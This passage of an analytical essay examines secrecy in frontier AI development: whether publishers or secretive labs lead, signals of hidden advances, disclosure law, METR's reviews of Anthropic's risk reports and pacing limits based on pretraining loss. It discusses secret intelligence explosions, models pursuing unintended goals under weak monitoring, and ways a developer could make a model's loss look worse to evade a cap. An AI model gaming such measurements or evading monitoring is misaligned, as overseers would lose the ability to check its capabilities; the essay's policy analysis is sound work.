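The value of this help depends on who else can use it. If outside work adds 0.5 to every organisation's rate in the original example, because secretive developers can read it too, the publishers' share rises from 14% to 23% and the leaders' falls to 68%. If the work helps only the publishers, perhaps because outsiders build it around the publishers' particular designs, their share rises to 33%. The smaller rise is probably closer to the truth, because most ideas about training carry over to other developers' models.

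Publishing may also help organisations recruit. DeepSeek pays junior researchers much less than OpenAI and Anthropic do, and the chance to publish may be one reason they accept. Living costs and restrictions on working abroad could also explain why they do. However, SSI hired more than 50 people without offering them much chance to publish, so a famous founder and plenty of money can also attract staff.

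Publishers' biggest obstacle is keeping a lead after disclosing their method. Unless a publisher had far more chips than its rivals, it would have to stop publishing at the right moment. If each publisher had a 50% chance of stopping in time, half of its successes would really belong to a secretive organisation, and the publishers' 14% would fall to 7%.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on leaking insights

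In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one team could pull far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky thought a single team could make a decisive advance. In his view, general intelligence depends on a fairly small number of deep insights, which one team might put together. Once its AI could improve its own design, each improvement would help it find the next, and it might overtake the rest of the world in weeks or even hours, too fast for rivals to copy it. He also doubted that AI systems with different designs could easily share what they had learned.

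Hanson expected progress to come from many modest tools and a large store of knowledge. He thought no single team could produce all of these, so teams would copy, buy and trade them, and the gains would spread through the economy. He compared this to the industrial revolution, which began in Britain but soon enriched its neighbours. He accepted that one team could win if innovations were unusually "lumpy", with a few worth far more than the rest, but he saw little evidence that AI would be like that.

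Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Within three days it was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky pointed out that a simple, general design had overtaken years of accumulated human knowledge without teams trading parts. Hanson replied that one program for one board game is little evidence about systems that must do many different things.

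Evidence since then supports Hanson on leakage. Followers usually match the leaders' public models within four to eight months. Data, which is close to what he meant by a store of knowledge, has contributed more to recent pretraining than new recipes have. DeepSeek showed that distillation works between models with different designs when it trained Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its R1 model. AI systems can therefore share what they have learned more easily than Yudkowsky expected.

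Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about lumpiness. Systems built on the same basic architecture now write software, prove theorems and translate languages. The transformer and one other change account for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. AI systems have also begun to speed up the research that produces their successors, though so far this has happened over months and years, in companies with enormous amounts of compute.

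The two men now disagree mainly about whether secrets will leak faster as research speeds up. The previous section's central estimate of a developer's hidden efficiency advantage was 2.3 times, based on threefold progress a year and a nine-month lag. If AI doubles the pace of research, so that a year brings ninefold progress, the advantage rises to 5.2 times unless secrets also leak sooner. Faster research could shorten the lag by helping rivals rediscover methods, but changing jobs and completing a new training run would each still take months.

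### Secret intelligence explosions

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI so quickly that they soon surpass people at almost everything. Yudkowsky imagined that a small team might start one. More recent arguments mostly concern a leading company that already has the compute and could keep the process secret.

Large projects usually leak because many people know about them. A company whose AI systems did most of its research would need only a few people who understood the whole project. It could monitor everything the AI systems did and erase their memories. It could also switch data centres from serving customers to running research instead of building new ones, and pay for the project by selling weaker models.

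The company might want to hide what was happening for fear that rivals would race harder, that foreign spies would steal the model or that its own government would take control. An employee who raised the alarm might not convince anyone, since AI companies and their staff have made dramatic claims for years.

In the race model, a leader whose internal AI doubled its rate of success from 1 to 2 would raise its chance of being first from 28% to 43% if its rivals' rates stayed the same. But the other leaders have similar tools, so their rates would probably rise too. This is one of the main objections to a secret explosion. Another is that the company would still depend on investors, who want to see growth, and on suppliers, who know how many chips it buys.

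The leaks to Axios and the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are evidence against complete secrecy. But these disclosures came while the companies still relied heavily on human researchers. They also left out the methods, so outsiders learned that something important was happening and roughly how fast, but not enough to catch up.

### Developers that sell their models but hide their methods

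The answer to the question in this section's title depends heavily on what we call the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their methods but sell their models to millions of people. The original example gives very different results under three definitions of a secretive organisation:

| A secretive organisation is one that | Chance that it is first |
|---|---|
| Withholds its methods | 86% |
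| Withholds its best model as well | 44% |
| Sells nothing at all | 3% |

The 86% figure covers the three leaders and the unwatched group combined. The 44% figure depends on an assumed 50% chance that a leader would keep the decisive model in-house, which is a guess loosely based on the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

Google DeepMind is hard to classify because it still publishes a lot of research, some of it after a delay. Counting it as a publisher would raise the publishers' share from 14% to 42% without changing anything about the race. It makes more sense to classify a developer by how it treats its most valuable methods, and by that test Google DeepMind is secretive.

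To judge whether the literature will contain the next decisive advance before it happens, the right test is whether developers withhold their methods. But whether the public will be able to see and test the result depends more on whether the developer sells its best model. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) argued that systems considerably ahead of public ones were increasingly staying inside companies, and gave OpenAI's Olympiad model as an example. At the time, OpenAI was selling GPT-5 while keeping this better model from customers.

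## Watching for unpublished advances and warning of them

A developer that hides an advance can leave traces other than the chips and data centres described in the previous section. Its researchers may stop publishing on a subject, its products may do things that known methods can't explain, it may make unusual hires, or someone may leak the secret. These signs also appear for ordinary reasons, so a watcher needs to know how often each one appears when nothing is hidden.

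### Missing papers on nuclear fission

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb. Intelligence later confirmed the Western project's existence.

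Flerov was also suspicious because American physicists had not responded to an important discovery of his. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had found that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet bomb project, recalled in a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

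Flerov was right, but the same silence had begun two years earlier, when it was much weaker evidence of a bomb project. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors around June 1940 asking them to send papers on fission to his committee before publication. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject, without any government involvement. The official uranium committee had been almost inactive that spring. A Soviet physicist who noticed the missing papers in late 1940 and inferred a large American bomb project would have been premature.

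German physicists also stopped publishing on fission once the war began, and they never came close to a bomb. The silence showed that physicists in both countries thought fission was important, but not how far they had got. In wartime Europe, silence was also a less specific sign of interest in fission, because scientists there withheld work on anything remotely military.

An AI company's silence would be most suspicious if it covered one promising subject while the company still employed the researchers who had worked on it and still published on other things. A general policy, such as Google DeepMind's six-month embargo, would reduce the number of papers on many subjects at once. Researchers also sometimes drop a subject because it has stopped working, or write it up in technical reports that a count of conference papers misses. If they moved to another subject and published on that, the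 old one was probably a dead end.

### Results, hiring and leaks

A result that known methods can't explain is better evidence of an unpublished advance than an organisation's silence, because it shows that something works. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 were such a result. The usual causes of a false alarm are extra computation, help from an expert, and test questions that leaked into the training data. A watcher can rule out much of this by giving the best public model the same problems and the same amount of computation, or by testing the new system on fresh problems.

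Even when outsiders correctly suspect that an organisation is hiding something, they can easily misjudge what it is. Some suspected a hidden weakness in IBM's cipher, when its designers were hiding a defence.

Hiring is a weaker signal. If a company recruits many specialists in one narrow subject and they stop publishing, it may be working on that subject in secret. But when Renaissance hired Peter Brown and Robert Mercer from IBM in 1993, an observer could reasonably but wrongly have guessed that the fund was working on machine translation. Companies also hire in bursts because they have just raised money or want to weaken a rival.

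A hiring freeze is also hard to interpret. A developer might hire fewer junior staff because its AI systems do most of its research, or because it is short of cash. Fast hiring can itself speed up research. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the company's recent acceleration (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

Leaks are the most direct signal of unpublished advances. Reuters' report on Q* in November 2023 gave about ten months' warning of OpenAI's first reasoning model, but the rumours about Safe Superintelligence's model were still unconfirmed in December 2026. Leaked claims can also be exaggerated, because employees are sometimes impressed by a demonstration that later proves unrepresentative.

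A leak can also lead someone to the right answer by accident. In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard heard about a telegram to a colleague in New York saying that Frédéric Joliot's experiments in Paris were secret. Szilard concluded that Joliot was working on fission. He was right, but Weart found that Joliot had only begun his fission experiments after the colleague left Paris, and that it isn't clear what the telegram was about. Judging the reliability of leaks by the number of correct guesses would mean counting this one as a success.

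Whistleblowers may not come forward when warnings are most needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that only a few teams, company leaders and security staff would know about a secret project's latest systems. He expects the leaders to tell the White House early. If an employee then went public, the president would already be on the company's side and could help to discredit the employee. This is speculation, but if he is right, the absence of whistleblowers is only weak evidence that no company is making secret advances.

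### Combining weak signals

Suppose a watcher follows 100 developers, five of which have a hidden advance, and looks for a signal that appears in 80% of true cases and 20% of the others. It will appear at four of the five developers with an advance and at 19 of the other 95. Only 4 of the 23 alarms are real, so

probability after one signal = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

A second, independent signal with the same accuracy would appear in 80% of the four true cases, or 3.2, and in 20% of the 19 false ones, or 3.8. The probability of a hidden advance rises to 3.2/7, or about 46%. Even after two fairly good signals, then, it is slightly more likely that there is no hidden advance.

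Independence here means that one false alarm does not make another more likely. Signals are often not independent. A company that is about to sell shares may hire quickly, talk up its research and attract journalists, all at once. Two news stories that rely on the same employee are hardly better evidence than one. If the second signal appears in half of the cases where the first was a false alarm, instead of a fifth, it raises the probability to only about 25%.

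| What the watcher has seen | Probability of a hidden advance |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One signal | 17% |
| Two independent signals | 46% |
| Two signals that often share a false cause | 25% |
| One signal, from developers that hide 60% of true cases | 10% |
| No signal, after a proper search | 1.3% |

The last row assumes that developers aren't trying to hide. If they suppress the signal in 60% of true cases, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability only from 5% to about 4%.

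All the percentages in this example are invented. Watchers could estimate the actual false-alarm rates by listing every reported breakthrough or sudden silence of the past few years and checking a year later what had caused it. The rate for true cases is harder to find, because an advance that nobody discovers can't go on the list.

It also matters who hears the warning. Flerov's letter urged Stalin to build a bomb. Szilard helped start the American programme because he feared a German bomb, which Germany was nowhere near building. A public warning about a secret lead in AI could likewise make rivals race harder, even if the warning were wrong. At 17% or 46%, it is usually better to ask someone with access to check.

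### What the law requires

Few people have a right to that access. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into law.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that includes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

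The summaries are confidential. Developers don't have to publish a report on a new model until they make it available to others. The law is about catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A model that doubled the speed of a company's research would not have to appear in any public document, provided the company's framework covered internal use in general terms.

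SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, if they have good reason to think that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. An engineer who revealed only that the company was a year ahead of everyone else would probably not qualify.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to assess risks throughout development and to send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. The public gets a summary at most. The act also requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, which could give officials early warning of a large model.

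The code leaves a gap for models that never reach the market. The AI Act's preamble excludes models used only in internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this excludes a research model, though regulators could reply that research is essential to the company's products.

US federal policy leaves most of this monitoring and warning to the companies. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety. A leaked draft bill by Anthropic would have introduced federal rules and overridden much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

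He also cites a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's framework for complying with frontier AI rules contains nothing binding about internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and said the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

Companies sometimes disclose more than they have to. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed an unreleased model that it called Model 2 and had no plans to ship, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic described it as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. It disclosed the model in a risk report that covered the period to 15 July and was published on 14 August, so outsiders learned about the company's best internal model roughly a month late. They usually wait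 much longer to learn about unreleased models, but Anthropic could leave such a model out of its next report.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR reviewed that risk report in stages. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

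Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to be very dangerous. They gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So a careful reader of the public version would have been too optimistic, and the reviewers could say so without describing the examples. But a reviewer who only reads a company's report can't find what the report left out. This limitation matters more for hidden advances than for known weaknesses, since a company could leave its best model out of the report.

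METR had much more access for its later work on research speed. From mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training runs and interviews with researchers. METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. Brinsa reports that METR also learned when most employees could first use each model, the date outsiders need to measure release lags.

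With this evidence METR could check one of Anthropic's public statements. In August the company had said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought a higher figure plausible but considered the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with these numbers, but it gave readers little idea how close they were to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

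METR could also distinguish between causes that outsiders could not tell apart. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR subjectively estimated that, by October, AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast as before.

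Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of these judgements, and METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than it would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but said the redacted details could show competitors how to go faster.

Anthropic removed nothing from the review of misalignment but a great deal from the assessment of research speed. This may be partly because the misalignment reviewers had seen less, but research speed was also much closer to the company's methods, which a company will protect most. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, fits this pattern. METR said that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Outside reviewers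 can therefore probably tell the public a lot about risk, a fair amount about speed and very little about how a developer got ahead.

The value of an audit also depends on the auditor's independence. In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR also discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies.

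METR doesn't take payment from the companies for this work, and it has criticised Anthropic sharply. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier risk report did not support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence. I therefore think the companies' power to end access is a more serious problem than the social ties, because an evaluator who expects to need access next year has a reason to be careful about criticising them this year.

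### Limits based on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants developers to agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet some concrete milestone. This could help anyone watching for hidden advances, because a developer would have to measure its unreleased models and show the result to somebody.

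Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version of the proposal in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They support it but think other ways to slow AI down would work better.

One weakness is that a developer can make a model look worse than it is. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some correct tokens. The manipulation would be harder to spot if a developer took a model with a loss of 0.70 and trained it to give almost no probability (e⁻²⁰) to 1% of the tokens in the test. Each of those tokens would then have a loss of 20, which would raise the average by about 0.19. At 0.89, the model would look barely better than GPT-4.

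Auditors could catch this trick by reading the training code, or by training the model a little more to see whether its loss suddenly falls. Some cases would be harder to judge. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to start training its models to predict several tokens at once, and this might also raise the loss on the standard test.

A limit also reverses the developer's incentives, because a company close to the limit wants its reported loss to be high, whereas a company that publishes its loss to impress people wants it to be low. Past figures that proved accurate are therefore little reassurance about figures reported under a limit.

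Comparing developers should be easier, although OpenAI and Anthropic have so far used different test data. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build one dataset for everybody. The dataset would need to stay secret and contain more than code, and developers would have to report loss per character. Even then, the comparison would miss most gains from reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that developers could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. If so, a limit on pretraining loss might do little to slow the most important kind of progress.

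Their most serious objection is that researchers would keep discovering better methods while the cap stopped developers from using them. The earlier central estimate of a developer's hidden efficiency was 2.3 times, from threefold progress a year and a nine-month lag. If a cap lasted a year and nobody published anything in the meantime, the unpublished advantage would grow to

3^(0.75 + 1) ≈ 6.8

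A spy or a departing employee could then take a year of unused discoveries to a developer that had not agreed to the cap. Or the cap could end, and every developer would train a much better model at once. The jump would surprise outsiders even though the research behind it had been steady.

Larsen and colleagues reply that delay can still be worthwhile, unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. They also point out that nearly every way of slowing AI down creates some kind of backlog. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well, which would shrink the backlog but require inspectors to monitor research, the thing developers most want to hide. I think shared loss measurements are worth having soon. A binding limit needs auditors who can inspect training code and data, and no such auditing system exists yet.

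### The case against secrecy and the case against openness

Kokotajlo objects to building advanced AI in secret mainly because too few people would check it. He guesses that companies usually announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appears. He expects them to wait longer once they have AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. During that time, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy while using it to build even stronger ones. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system with the wrong goals that its makers believe is safe. If they did get the goals right, a tiny group would hold enormous power and be tempted to abuse it.

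He used to favour secrecy because he feared that openness would start a race that the least careful developer would win. He no longer does, because he thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. Foreign governments will also find out about secret work, as Soviet spies did with the Manhattan Project while it was hidden from the US Congress.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument on the other side in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness was mostly good in the short term, because more people can use an idea once it is public. But he worried that around the arrival of very advanced AI, openness about code and science would narrow the gap between rivals, so a developer that paused to make its system safe might be overtaken.

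For example, a developer with a six-month lead can spend up to six months on safety and still finish first. If it publishes its methods and the lead shrinks to one month, it has only one month. But a lead only helps if the developer uses the time for safety, and Kokotajlo doubts that a company racing in secret would.

The history of fission supports Bostrom's view about methods. In early 1939, Szilard and his friends tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to delay their papers on neutrons from fission. Joliot's group in Paris refused, partly because they expected somebody else to publish first. According to Weart, after the Paris group published its estimate of the number of neutrons that April, scientists wrote to the German government about the possibilities, and a British physicist decided to warn his own government.

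Withholding a single number may also have mattered a great deal, because publishing it might have helped Germany towards an atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This makes it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split more uranium. Fermi wanted to publish the figure, which would have helped science, but agreed to keep it secret. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on deuterium, which they never had enough of.

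Bostrom and Kokotajlo disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bostrom favoured openness about safety measures and about developers' goals. Kokotajlo does not want companies to release the weights of dangerous models. They differ mainly over openness about capabilities. Bostrom thought it might also tighten the race, while Kokotajlo thinks the public needs to know what the latest systems can do.

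News of a capability helps rivals. If Anthropic did reproduce the technique behind o1 within two weeks, OpenAI's announcement helped it a great deal. But the leading developers are already close together and hear many of each other's secrets. Legislators, outside scientists and the public would learn most from disclosure, because they have far fewer other ways to find out. I therefore find Kokotajlo more convincing on disclosing capabilities and Bostrom more convincing on disclosing methods.

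### Disclosures that reveal capability without methods

Kokotajlo suggests several rules. Once a company's models passed a certain score on agreed benchmarks, it would have to publish its best internal results on every important measure. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes its systems are not endangering people, and let its employees criticise the document in public without approval.

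These and the other disclosures discussed above differ a lot in what they give away:

| Disclosure | What outsiders learn | What rivals could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Date when staff first used each model | The release lag | Almost nothing |
| Best internal benchmark scores | How far private models are ahead | Which skills are worth pursuing |
| Loss on a shared secret test | Progress in pretraining | How well the methods work, but not what they are |
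| Computer-checked proofs | That a model can solve a hard problem | Some of the mathematics, but not the training method |
| Monitored access for researchers | How the model behaves on new tasks | Some of its skills, by distillation |
| Safety case | Why the developer thinks its systems are safe | Possibly some training details |

Outsiders would learn the most if researchers had access, but this kind of access is the hardest to protect. If 10,000 researchers each made 100 exchanges a month, they would collect a million answers each month, more than six times the total Anthropic accused DeepSeek of harvesting. The company could limit each account and watch for copying, but it would have to trust a large group of people.

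Publishing internal benchmark scores is a good compromise if an outside evaluator runs some of the tests. A developer that chose its own tests could make a hidden model look weaker or stronger than it is. Developers could also publish the scores three months late, which would protect a short commercial lead but still reveal a long one.

A developer could let outsiders date its secret methods later. In 1939, Szilard proposed that physicists keep sending their papers to journals, which would certify who had made each discovery first but delay printing the papers. Today a developer could write a document describing a method and publish its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that is calculated from the document but doesn't reveal its contents. When the developer released the document, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the document existed when the hash was published.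 Researchers could then measure method lags directly, at least for the methods that developers chose to reveal.
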